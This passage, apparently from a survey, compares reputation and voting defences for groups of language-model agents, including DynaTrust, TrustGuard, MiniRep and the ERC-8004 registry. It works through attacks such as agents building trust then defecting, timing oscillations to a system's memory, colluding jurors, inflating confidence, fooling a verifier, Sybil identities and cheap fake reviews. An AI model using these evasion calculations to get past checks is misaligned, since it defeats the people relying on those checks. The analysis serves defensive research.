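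Combining a penalty with forgetting does better on both counts. With Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor at 0.95, as in the table's third row, even an endless good record counts as only 20 good acts. The attacker can commit four bad acts instead of 23, and the share of bad acts it can sustain hardly changes. But forgetting puts honest agents at risk. With a long memory, an agent whose instructions the jury wrongly flags one time in ten is safe once it has an established record, because 10% is well below the 19% limit. With only about 20 acts in memory, a run of wrong flags will eventually push its score below 0.3.

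Raising the penalty has a similar drawback. The penalty factor has to exceed 233 for one bad act to isolate an agent with 100 good ones. But at that level, the system would eventually isolate any honest agent that it wrongly flagged on more than about 1% of its acts. DynaTrust raises false alarms on 2.2% of ordinary tasks. If each task counted as one act, honest agents would avoid isolation in the long run only if the penalty factor were below about 104. At that level, an agent with 100 good acts could still commit two bad ones without being isolated.

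High penalties affect new agents most. With a penalty factor of 10, an honest agent that the jury wrongly flags after its first four good acts immediately drops below the threshold. The same mistake lowers the score of an agent with 100 good acts only to 0.91. The rule is therefore most lenient with agents that have long good records, and a patient attacker would have one too.

A designer has to choose which weakness to accept. A long memory lets an attacker build up trust before attacking, a short one lets it regain trust quickly afterwards, and harsh penalties remove honest agents that make mistakes. For most groups, a moderate penalty with some forgetting looks like the best compromise, if the audit raises few false alarms.

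### TrustGuard and oscillating behaviour

Designers of file-sharing networks faced the same choice twenty years earlier. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, studied computers that build up a reputation, exploit it and build it up again. Their trust score for each time interval combines three quantities: the agent's average rating R in the current interval, its history H over a fixed number of past intervals, and the change D = R − H. The score is

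T = αR + βH + γD,

where γ is small if behaviour has improved and larger if it has worsened. (Here α and β are fixed weights, unlike the counts in DynaTrust.) The form comes from control engineering, where controllers commonly react to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate of change.

The history H can be a plain average of past ratings, but Srivatsa and colleagues also tried a pessimistic version that weights each past interval by 1/R, the inverse of its rating, so bad intervals count more. This makes H the harmonic mean of the past ratings. With nine intervals rated 1 and one rated 0.1, the plain average is 0.91 and the harmonic mean is 0.53.

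One of their experiments uses the weights α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and γ = 0.05 for improvements or 0.2 for declines. With these weights, a single rating of 0.1 lowers the score of an agent with a perfect history from 1 to 0.64. If the agent then behaves perfectly and the memory covers ten intervals, its score stays at about 0.64 until the bad interval drops out of memory. With the plain average, the score would be back up to 0.93 one interval after the lapse. The pessimistic history slows recovery without keeping the score low forever, which neither the moving average nor the halving rule achieves.

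But it doesn't distinguish a lapse from an attack, so an honest agent with one bad interval waits just as long as an attacker. The experiments also reacted more mildly to declines than Srivatsa and colleagues recommend. They advise setting γ for declines above β, but used a γ of 0.2 and a β of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the first bad interval in the example would have taken the score almost to zero.

To compare rules, Srivatsa and colleagues define an attacker's cost as the long-run average of its behaviour minus its trust score. The cost is high if the attacker has to behave much better than its score reflects, and low if it keeps trust it no longer deserves. In simulations of about 1,000 computers, attackers that alternated between good and bad behaviour had almost no cost under a simple non-adaptive score. When attackers switched every ten time units, TrustGuard with memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals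 produced costs in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. Part of the last increase may be due to the greater weight they gave history when they lengthened the memory.

An attacker that knows the length of the system's memory can time its behaviour to match. If the system remembers five intervals, the lowest-cost strategy is to oscillate with a period of five, since nothing older counts. Regular oscillation had the lowest cost of the four patterns tested. Switching at random times cost attackers 2.28 times as much, choosing random levels of good behaviour 2.08 times, and drifting smoothly up and down 1.36 times. Attackers that switched at random sometimes delayed exploiting their reputation, and attackers that drifted gained less from each gradual decline than from a sudden one.

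Long memories require storage, which was a practical concern in networks where every computer kept records on many others. TrustGuard therefore keeps detailed records of recent intervals and increasingly coarse ones of older intervals. One value covers the last interval, the next covers the two before it, the next the four before those, and so on, so eight values cover about 256 intervals. In one simulation, an attacker misbehaved for 100 straight time units. With a plain memory of ten intervals, it regained its reputation in ten units, but with the coarser records the bad period still counted against it. Storage is much less of a constraint for a team of language-model agents, but the same structure could keep the prompt short if agents read each other's records.

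TrustGuard also exposes a weakness in DynaTrust's jury. Many reputation systems assume that an agent that does good work also gives honest ratings, but Srivatsa and colleagues point out that a competitor could provide excellent service while badmouthing its rivals. DynaTrust makes this assumption when it weights a juror's vote by the trust the juror earned from its own instructions. The published update rule changes only the sender's score, so a juror loses no trust when it votes to let an accomplice's attack through. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could dominate the jury for one subject and protect its members. Since the system picks jurors whose roles fit the task, two or three colluding agents in the same speciality may be enough.

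TrustGuard instead has each agent give more weight to raters whose past ratings of shared partners resemble its own, regardless of how good those raters' own service is. In simulations, this worked better than weighting ratings by trust score when many agents were malicious or when they colluded. A similar score for jurors, based on whether their past verdicts turned out to be right, would at least separate skill at writing code from reliability in judging it.

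### The first defection

None of these rules can prevent an agent's first defection. Suppose two agents have identical records of 100 right answers, but on the next question one will answer honestly and the other will defect. Their records don't yet differ, so any formula that uses only the record gives both the same score, and a system that trusts the first agent also trusts the second. The system could withhold trust from both, but then agents couldn't earn trust through a good record.

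The rules differ only in what happens after an agent defects, which matters little to an attacker that needs to defect only once. Building a long record may not cost the attacker much either, because an agent that is paid for good work makes a profit while it waits.

A designer can still limit the damage in advance by capping the weight an agent can earn, however good its record. A cap can work with very little loss of accuracy, as in the example of one strong agent among four weak ones. Requiring longer records for more important decisions also helps, though it only delays a patient attacker.

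Stopping the first defection outright requires evidence from the current task. DynaTrust gets this evidence from its auditor and jury, which read the instruction itself and can block an attack even from an agent with a perfect score. In a debate over a factual question, the equivalent would be checking an agent's answer and reasoning before giving its vote full weight.

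## MiniRep: checking the current answer as well as the record

MiniRep, the reputation system by Zhang and colleagues, scores every answer before the vote and uses the scores to raise or lower the weights that agents have earned, in order to catch even an agent's first defection. Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of reputation against majority voting, comparing how MiniRep, a plain majority vote and five systems that rely on the record alone perform under attack.

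### Asking agents how confident they are

The easiest evidence to get about a current answer is the agent's own confidence in it. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a voting rule that uses this confidence and keeps no record of past performance. Each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then returns the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties, so an answer held by one agent with a confidence of 1 beats an answer held by six agents at 0.95.

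The MiniRep experiments measured confidence in two ways: by asking the agent for a number between 0 and 1, and by using a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. In the main tests, one agent ran on a stronger model and six on a weaker one, and each task had ten questions that tended to separate the two models. When all seven agents could communicate, the probe raised their average accuracy from 14% (one agent in seven) to 100%, both on school mathematics and on a test of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Stated confidence raised it from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on the safety test.

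The six weaker agents were less capable, but they didn't lie about their confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added an adversary that did, repeating a weak model's answers and always reporting a confidence of 1. With four strong agents, two weak ones and this adversary, confidence voting lowered the strong agents' accuracy on competition mathematics from about 80% to between 41% and 50%, depending on which agents could communicate. In another test, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol each solved every problem from a mathematics tournament on their own, but three adversaries cut their accuracy to 10%. A plain majority vote on the first answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven agents had the right answer.

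A probe is harder to fool with words, but it needs access to the model's internals. When the agents come from different companies, a malicious agent's operator would supply those internals.

Lee and colleagues instead have each agent score the answers it receives, discard up to three that score below its own, and then revise. This kept accuracy in the GPT-5.6 Sol test at 93%, still lower than a majority vote on the first answers would have achieved. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote. MiniRep also does not let agents grade themselves, but it moves the grading to a central system that keeps records.

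### Seven attacks on a vote

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker controls up to a fixed number of agents, which keep their identities and always answer on time. They drew up seven attacks, partly from a survey of attacks on reputation systems and partly from mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

- **Random coordinated:** the malicious agents all submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer.
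- **Optimized coordinated:** they search for the wrong answer that they expect to affect the result most.
- **Diverse collusion:** they submit different-looking solutions that support the same wrong conclusion.
- **On-off:** they answer honestly until they have good reputations, then attack on every task.
- **Adaptive:** they also build up reputations first, but afterwards only some of them attack on a given task.
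- **Arithmetic operator:** an agent writes an honest solution and changes one operation, such as a plus to a minus.
- **Boundary value:** an agent changes one limit or constant in an honest solution, such as "less than" to "at most" in a program.

In both the on-off and adaptive attacks, an agent builds a good reputation and then defects. The last two attacks need no coordination and leave most of the solution intact, so someone skimming it could easily miss the fault.

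### Scoring the current answer

MiniRep's first module, the response analyser, rates each answer without knowing the correct one. It starts with an agreement score. Support among all the agents makes up 45% of this score, support across different models 25%, and agreement with the leading answer after leaving out a clone group 15%. The remaining 15% depends on whether copies of the same model agree with each other and on how concentrated the answers are overall. Copies of one model count as a single source throughout.

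The analyser also uses a verifier, a small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The verifier's prediction normally makes up 75% of the quality score, and agreement makes up the other 25%. If the verifier gives a strongly supported answer a low rating, the prediction's share drops to 64%. The prediction also partly reflects agreement, because the verifier's input includes how many agents gave each answer.

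A separate behaviour detector, a small neural network, estimates whether an answer is part of an attack. Its eleven inputs include disagreement with the group, unusual length, and phrases that tell other agents to ignore their instructions or falsely claim a consensus. The analyser usually flags an answer only if the verifier rates it as probably wrong and the detector rates it as suspicious, so an honest mistake alone should not trigger a flag. The analyser can flag at most 30% of the agents on any task.

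### From scores to votes

The second module, the aggregator, adjusts the weight that each agent has earned from its record. For an agent that the analyser hasn't recently flagged, the adjusted weight is

record weight × exp(3(q − q̃) − 8r),

where q is the answer's quality score, q̃ the median quality on this task and r a risk score. For an unflagged answer from an agent with no history of suspicion, r is a quarter of the combined evidence from the verifier and the detector. A flag raises r to at least 0.9 and multiplies the weight by another 0.01. Together these divide the weight by more than 130,000, so a flagged agent has practically no vote however good its record is.

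In the circle example from the first section, three malicious agents with good records oppose seven honest ones. Suppose each malicious agent has a record weight of 1 and each honest one 0.3. If votes are weighted by record alone, the wrong answer wins 3.0 to 2.1.

Now suppose the analyser gives the honest answers a quality of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.3, their combined risk evidence is 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, and no answer is flagged. The adjustment multiplies each honest weight by exp(−0.2) = 0.82 and each malicious weight by exp(−1.8 − 0.8) = 0.07, so the right answer now wins by 1.72 to 0.22.

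Leaving aside recent changes and suspicion, an agent's record weight still rises with roughly the ninth power of its average scores. An agent that averages 0.9 gets about 33 times the weight of one that averages 0.6. If these scores were accuracies, the log-odds weights would differ by a factor of only 5.4. An attacker with an outstanding record therefore starts with a large advantage in weight, which the check on its current answer has to cancel.

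### The cap on clone groups

The aggregator also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. If a clone group has m members and its heaviest member has weight p, the group's total can't exceed

p × (1 + 0.15(√m − 1)).

Three equally weighted clones count as at most 1 + 0.15 × 0.732 = 1.11 agents, and ten clones as at most 1.32. By the formula for correlated votes in the first section, three agents are equivalent to 1.11 independent ones if the correlation between their votes is about 0.85. In Batra and colleagues' tests, the three copies that reconsidered alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters on questions where they had first disagreed. The cap may therefore be too strict for clones that answer separately and more accurate for clones that have debated.

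The cap restricts honest clones as much as malicious ones. Suppose the honest agents in the circle example form clone groups of three, two and two, while each attacker runs on a different model. With weights based on records alone, the cap would lower the honest agents' total from 2.1 to 0.97 and leave the attackers' total at 3.0. The cap protects the vote when one operator runs many copies of a model, but an attacker can avoid it by using several models. The system also has to know which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues expect a registry to supply this, which works only if operators report it truthfully.

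After applying the cap, the aggregator picks seven of the ten agents to vote. It tries to include at least three clone groups and no more than three agents from any one group, and it picks flagged agents last. It then reapplies the quality adjustment and the cap to those seven and adds up their votes.

### A record without true answers

The third module, the updater, changes the records once the group's answer is final. It keeps two averages of each agent's scores. The long-term average starts from a low prior that counts as much as 12 answers. The short-term average moves 30% of the way to a new score if that score is lower, but only 8% if it is higher. One answer rated 0.1 therefore lowers a short-term average of 0.9 to 0.66, and the agent then needs 11 answers rated 0.9 to bring it back above 0.8.

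A flag starts a cooldown of three tasks, during which the agent has almost no weight. Under the published formulas, most of the penalty then fades after about a dozen good answers. An attacker could exploit this by defecting once every dozen tasks, although the check on the current answer might still catch each attempt.

The updater never receives the true answer. Its feedback comes from the same analyser that judges the current task, so an agent whose attack goes unnoticed may improve its record. The record and the current check are therefore not independent safeguards. An agent whose errors the verifier regularly misses will get both high current scores and a good reputation.

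### Majority vote against the record-only systems

Zhang and colleagues used ten agents, three of them malicious, and 100 tasks from each of three datasets. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval Pro contains programming problems, and GoEmotions contains short comments in which the agents had to identify the emotions expressed. They built four groups from seven commercial models of different strength and chose the malicious agents in four different ways. Combining these with seven attacks gave 112 attacked runs per dataset. Every method received the same stored answers.

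All the record-only systems used the verifier's ratings as feedback after each task, and the seven agents with the highest weights voted on the next task.

- **Single metric** is the moving average from the previous section, which keeps 85% of the old score.
- **Beta** applies Jøsang and Ismail's rule without forgetting.
- **TrueSkill**, a rating system from online gaming, ranks the agents on each task and estimates each one's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Its weights favour agents with high skill and low uncertainty.
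- **Babylon**, an open-source reputation score, combines past performance with the number of tasks completed. Because it rewards participation, an agent with perfect ratings ends up with only about 2.6 times the weight of one rated zero on every well-formatted answer.
- **EigenTrust** comes from file-sharing networks, where Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, had computers rate one another and gave more weight to ratings from trusted computers.

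The table gives average scores in percent, first without an attack and then under attack. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping emotion labels.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval Pro | GoEmotions, exact match | GoEmotions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.25 → 43.75 | 79.50 → 51.75 | 18.50 → 10.71 | 36.42 → 27.89 |
| Single metric | 54.75 → 53.85 | 77.50 → 74.69 | 20.25 → 19.04 | 35.81 → 34.14 |
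| Beta | 55.25 → 54.37 | 76.75 → 73.87 | 21.50 → 19.59 | 35.89 → 34.87 |
| TrueSkill | 51.75 → 48.56 | 77.50 → 71.01 | 20.50 → 17.79 | 35.56 → 33.61 |
| Babylon | 54.25 → 52.54 | 77.00 → 72.20 | 20.50 → 18.05 | 35.64 → 33.72 |
| EigenTrust | 56.00 → 42.01 | 76.50 → 77.92 | 17.75 → 12.42 | 35.32 → 28.53 |
| MiniRep | 66.75 → 61.95 | 77.75 → 78.15 | 21.75 → 21.16 | 34.42 → 33.94 |

Without an attack, the majority vote beat every record-only system on MATH, on HumanEval Pro and on the F1 measure. Under attack, nearly all of those systems beat the majority vote, often by a wide margin. On MATH, Beta scores 4 points lower than a majority vote when every agent is honest and 10.6 points higher under attack. Beta therefore has the higher average score only if more than about 27% of runs contain such an attack. On HumanEval Pro, the threshold is about 11%.

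The majority vote's large loss on HumanEval Pro probably has a lot to do with how the experiment counts agreement between programs. Two programs count as the same answer only if they have the same structure. Honest agents seldom write identical code, so seven correct programs may get one vote each while three colluders who submit the same faulty program give it three votes. The rule also tests each program on the task's examples, but a program with a subtle fault can pass them. Grouping programs by their output would be fairer to the majority vote.

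EigenTrust's uneven results also have more to do with the experiment than with the original method. In Kamvar and colleagues' version, each computer i divides its trust among the others, giving computer j a share cᵢⱼ, and the trust scores t come from repeating

tⱼ ← (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a pⱼ,

where p gives extra trust to a few computers known to be honest and a sets how much. The inventors call these pre-trusted computers essential because they break up groups of colluders that rate each other highly. Zhang and colleagues had neither peer ratings nor pre-trusted agents, so every agent in their version passes on the same ratings from the verifier. The repetition then has no effect, and with ten agents each weight is simply

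0.85 cⱼ + 0.015,

where cⱼ is zero for any agent whose average rating is 0.5 or less. If no agent averages above 0.5, all the weights are equal. This seems to have happened often on MATH, where the verifier rated about 45% of the answers without an attack as low quality. An attacker's answer reached the vote on 94.8% of attacked tasks under EigenTrust, almost the same as the 95.2% for seven agents picked at random. On HumanEval Pro, the verifier rated only about 6% of such answers as low quality, and EigenTrust was the best record-only system under attack.

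### Where MiniRep's lead comes from

MiniRep's clearest success is on MATH, where it led the best alternative by 7.5 points without an attack and by 7.6 under attack. It also had the highest score in 84 of the 112 attacked runs. But the attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points and Beta's by only 0.9, so its lead over Beta shrank from 11.5 points to 7.6.

MiniRep was not much better than Beta at keeping attackers' answers from winning, either. At least one attacker's answer reached the vote on 51% of attacked tasks with MiniRep and 31% with Beta. When one did, it matched the final answer 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with Beta. Multiplying these averages suggests that an attacker's answer won on about 13% of attacked tasks with either system, though the comparison is rough. MiniRep's advantage on MATH therefore seems to come mainly from picking right answers more often, whether or not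 an attacker is present.

The record can't explain that advantage, because the record-only systems got the same ratings and did worse than a majority vote when there was no attack. MiniRep differs from them mainly in using the verifier before the vote instead of after it. The clone cap may also contribute to the advantage. A vote weighted by the verifier's current scores, with no memory, might achieve most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a vote or MiniRep without its learned scores, and they acknowledge that isolating those scores' effect would take a separate experiment.

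The record provides much of the protection on code, whereas the current check provides most of it on mathematics. On HumanEval Pro, the analyser flagged only about 10% of the attackers' programs, yet MiniRep scored 78.15% under attack. EigenTrust, which had only the record, scored 77.92%. The majority vote used the same rule for choosing between programs but scored 51.75%, so most of the protection must have come from learning which agents to exclude.

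With no attackers, MiniRep scored 1.75 points below the majority vote on HumanEval Pro and 2 points below it on GoEmotions F1. The GoEmotions figures don't isolate the effect of the weights, because MiniRep picks one agent's complete set of labels while the other methods combine labels from several agents. That difference may explain why MiniRep did well on exact matches but not on partial credit. On MATH, the gain disappeared in the group with only weaker models, where MiniRep scored 35.7% under attack and Beta scored 36.0%.

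Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier and the detector on five of the seven attacks, including on-off and adaptive, which is one reason to doubt the results. But MiniRep did about as well against the arithmetic and boundary attacks, which were kept out of training. It scored 61.0% and 62.4% against them on MATH, compared with an average of 62.1% for the five familiar attacks, and led the best alternative by 7 to 8 points. On HumanEval Pro, it stayed within half a point of EigenTrust on both. The analyser therefore doesn't depend on having seen a particular kind of fault. However, both unfamiliar attacks plant a small error in one agent's solution, so they are a weak test of how MiniRep would handle a new form of coordination.

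The settings also match the attack. MiniRep can flag up to three agents, and exactly three are malicious. This limit probably matters less than it seems, because on MATH the analyser flagged only about 35% of the attackers' answers and 9% of the honest agents' answers, an average of fewer than two flags per task. The size of the voting group may matter more. Seven agents vote and seven are honest, so a perfect ranking would exclude every attacker and no one else. With four attackers, at least one would always vote. The match between voters and honest agents also helps the record-only systems, but not the majority vote, which always includes all ten agents.

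False flags could become harmful over a long run. If the analyser flags an honest agent on 9% of tasks, independently each time, the three-task cooldown leaves that agent with almost no vote about a quarter of the time. Many of these flags probably fall on honest mistakes, which would make them less harmful on the current task. But the agent still has almost no vote on the next three tasks, where it may be right.

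### Agents that turn after 30 tasks

In the on-off and adaptive attacks, the malicious agents answered honestly for 30 tasks and could attack on the remaining 70. Zhang and colleagues report eight of these runs in detail, all on HumanEval Pro with seven agents from stronger models and three from weaker ones. The runs differ in which agents were malicious.

| Attack and run | Majority vote | Beta | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
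|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off, 1 | 45 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| On-off, 2 | 46 | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| On-off, 3 | 45 | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| On-off, 4 | 48 | 80 | 79 | 81 |
| Adaptive, 1 | 81 | 78 | 79 | 81 |
| Adaptive, 2 | 78 | 78 | 82 | 79 |
| Adaptive, 3 | 80 | 78 | 80 | 83 |
| Adaptive, 4 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 81 |

Compared with the best alternative in each run, MiniRep won five times by 1 to 3 points, tied twice and lost once by 3 points. These differences are small, since one point is a single program out of 100 and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests. The runs also reuse the same 100 tasks, so five wins out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, as are the 84 wins out of 112 on MATH. But beating the best alternative in each run is a demanding standard. Over all eight runs, MiniRep averaged 81.25% and EigenTrust 79.75%.

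The difference between the attacks is much clearer. The on-off attack lowered the majority vote from 83% to between 45% and 48%, while the adaptive attack lowered it by at most 5 points. When only some of the malicious agents attack, they cast fewer matching votes, so a majority vote does nearly as well as MiniRep. The adaptive attackers also used MiniRep's current records to choose who would attack, so this attack was not designed to do the most damage to a majority vote.

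The record-only systems coped surprisingly well with agents that turned. Beta never fell below 75%, compared with 79% without an attack, even though it never discounts old ratings. The attackers had only 30 tasks in which to build a record, and once they turned, they attacked at every opportunity and were rated each time. They also lost their place among the seven voters if they ranked even slightly below the honest agents. An attacker with hundreds of good answers, or one that defected rarely, would keep its place for longer, as the arithmetic for DynaTrust suggests. These runs show that a record can be used to remove an agent that turns early and keeps attacking, but they don't test patient attackers, which have the most to gain from a good reputation.

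### Persuasion and attacks on the verifier

The agents in the main tests did not debate. Zhang and colleagues stored each agent's first answer and gave the same answers to every method. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out persuasion, since an attacker could submit a false answer but not change another agent's. The results therefore apply to a vote taken before a debate, and the earlier experiments suggest that a majority vote already works best at that stage.

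After a debate, MiniRep's agreement score could favour the attacker. The analyser treats support from several models as evidence that an answer is right, and a persuasive adversary can create that support. It also exempts an answer from most flags if its agreement score and the consistency among copies of the same model are both at least 0.65, unless the answer contains one of the suspicious phrases. This exemption protects honest answers from a mistaken verifier, but a unanimous wrong answer would easily qualify for it too, and in Shu's panels one round of debate made 95% of the verdicts unanimous. The detector also looks for agents that change their answers between rounds, which might expose some of this influence, but this check only works when there are debate rounds.

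An attacker could also target the verifier. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested attackers that know how the screening models work. Such an attacker could write many versions of a wrong solution and submit the one that the verifier rates highest, much as the adversary in Amayuelas's experiments kept its most convincing draft. The verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, would have to reject wrong solutions that a far larger model had selected to fool it. If it failed, the attacker would gain weight on the current task and a better record for the next one. The anchor tasks that Tian and colleagues suggest would give the updater feedback that doesn't depend on the verifier.

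## Reputation where new identities are cheap: the ERC-8004 agent registry

All the systems described so far attach a record to a name and assume that each agent has one name and keeps it. A company can guarantee this for its own agents, but agents that belong to strangers need a shared register. Zhang and colleagues cite ERC-8004, a draft standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, as a possible source of the identities and model names that MiniRep needs. Its records are public, so the assumption that each agent keeps one name can be tested on a system in use.

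When new identities are easy to create, one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that a large network can't rule this out under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities. The network could make every newcomer solve a computing puzzle, but an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 newcomers. If newcomers solve the puzzle at different times, the attacker can pass as any number. If the network instead admits anyone vouched for by q existing members, q colluders can admit as many invented members as they like.

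The other attack is whitewashing, in which an attacker misbehaves until its reputation is ruined and then repairs it, often by returning under a new name. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, trace it mainly to systems that treat newcomers the same as members with a long good record.

A plain majority vote doesn't stop a Sybil attack. If any registered agent may vote, an attacker who registers eight agents outvotes seven honest ones. Trust weights could prevent this by giving unknown agents little or no weight, but only if the attacker can't fake the reviews that raise an agent's weight.

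### What ERC-8004 records

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner, and links to a file that describes the agent's services. In the deployed version, the owner can transfer the agent to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details.
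- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by running the task again.

In early drafts of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent authorised a client to review it when it accepted the client's task. One draft limited scores to between 0 and 100, and included a warning that fake identities could still inflate reputations. The deployed version lets any address post feedback on an agent, except addresses belonging to the agent's owner or an authorised operator, and accepts any score from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. Feedback can link to a file containing proof of payment, but the registry neither requires nor checks that proof.

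Dropping the authorisation step stops an agent from blocking reviews by clients who are likely to complain, but it also lets people who have never used the agent review it.

### Agents and reviews up to May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data run from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May and cover 173,473 agents and 155,300 pieces of feedback. They found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains.

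| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
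| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. Identities are easy to create in bulk, and one Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents. Some platforms register agents for their users, so bulk registration isn't necessarily an attack. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses.

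Few agents have enough reviews for a meaningful score. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) analyzed Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no reviewer and only about 0.5% had more than one. It also found that agents rarely reviewed each other.

Fewer than 1% of the pieces of feedback linked to a file that contained a payment proof or named a specific task or tool, which was the standard for evidence of an interaction. Reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402, a payment system for agents, relies on. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The others could have used a free service or paid in some other way, so their reviews may be genuine, but nobody else can tell.

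Even a genuine payment may not identify the agent that earned it. On Base, 669 pieces of feedback cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the same escrow account, which holds clients' money until a job is finished. The payment into escrow doesn't identify the job, and the account that eventually receives the money is usually not the one the agent registered.

### Signs of coordinated reviews

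Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's address got its first funds and flagging those whose funding led back to the same source. This evidence is only suggestive, because a platform may pay the first fees of many unrelated users. The flagged shares in the table could therefore include honest reviewers.

On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 pieces of feedback about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all feedback on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then did nothing further. Some automated reviews may come from harmless monitoring services, but even then, 20 or 80 addresses with the same funder don't provide 20 or 80 independent opinions.

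Flagged feedback doesn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had feedback from unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, however, had no feedback left from which to compute a score. Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

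### The price of a good record

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the selected feedback, so one extreme score can change it completely. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 pieces of feedback averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Limiting scores to 100 prevents this but doesn't make manipulation expensive. To raise the average of n scores from m to a target τ, an attacker needs

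k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with four scores averaging 80 needs four more scores of 100 to reach 90. The median agent in the data needed only one, at a typical cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. A median is harder to move than an average because the attacker has to supply about half of the scores, but for an agent with ten honest reviews on Base that would still cost only about three cents.

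At such prices, an attacker could buy vote weight for almost nothing. Suppose a debate system used the Beta rule to turn registry feedback into trust scores, then weighted each agent's vote by the log-odds of its score. Twenty fake good reviews would give an agent a score of 0.95 and a weight of 3.04, enough to outvote seven honest agents that are each right 60% of the time. On Base, the reviews would cost about five cents. The attacker wouldn't need 20 reviewers, because one address can review the same agent repeatedly, and Xiong and colleagues found a case where one did so 1,181 times.

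### When a new name pays

Suppose each agent's vote weight equals its trust score, newcomers start at 0.5, and an agent caught misleading the group has fallen to 0.1. Registering under a new name would give that agent five times as much weight. If each 0.1 of weight is worth $1 per vote to the agent, the new name is worth $4 more than the old one on the first vote.

The new name keeps its advantage after that. Under the Beta rule, a score of 0.1 corresponds to eight bad outcomes and no good ones, so the agent would need eight good outcomes to get back to 0.5. If it behaves well under either name, the new one is worth about $37 more over the first eight votes. Re-entry is profitable whenever a new name costs less than the value of the influence it restores.

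The starting score therefore limits how severely a system can punish. Once an agent's score falls below the starting score, a larger penalty makes no difference if the agent can leave and return under a new name. Long records of past behavior and harsh penalties are useful only if the agent has to keep its name. Re-entry also removes the benefit of negative weights, because the group no longer knows which agent should have one.

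### What the defences cost newcomers

The simplest defence is to give newcomers low starting scores. If newcomers in the example also started at 0.1, an agent couldn't restore its score by taking a new name, but an honest newcomer would need eight good outcomes to reach 0.5. In a registry where 95% of agents have no reviews, nearly all would still have the starting score. Only a starting score of zero would stop an attacker with many names, since 50 newcomers at 0.1 have as much combined weight as five agents with perfect scores.

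Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate, and anyone can change names between rounds. If everyone always trusts newcomers, a player can gain by cheating and then changing names. If players instead trust newcomers only until somebody cheats, and then all stop cooperating, one mistake or one malicious player ends all cooperation. With occasional mistakes and many players, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment until they have earned a good record. The same incentive to change names applies to voting on answers, although voting is a different problem.

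A deposit lets a system trust newcomers sooner, but it deters defection only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If defecting earns $500 and the system catches half of all defectors, the deposit has to be more than $1,000. An honest agent that wrongly loses one dispute in 50 would then lose an average of $20 per dispute. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees also exclude honest participants who expect to gain little, which would include many small developers. Xiong and colleagues suggest letting the deposit rise with a reviewer's influence, so that small participants could join cheaply but would have to deposit more to gain more influence.

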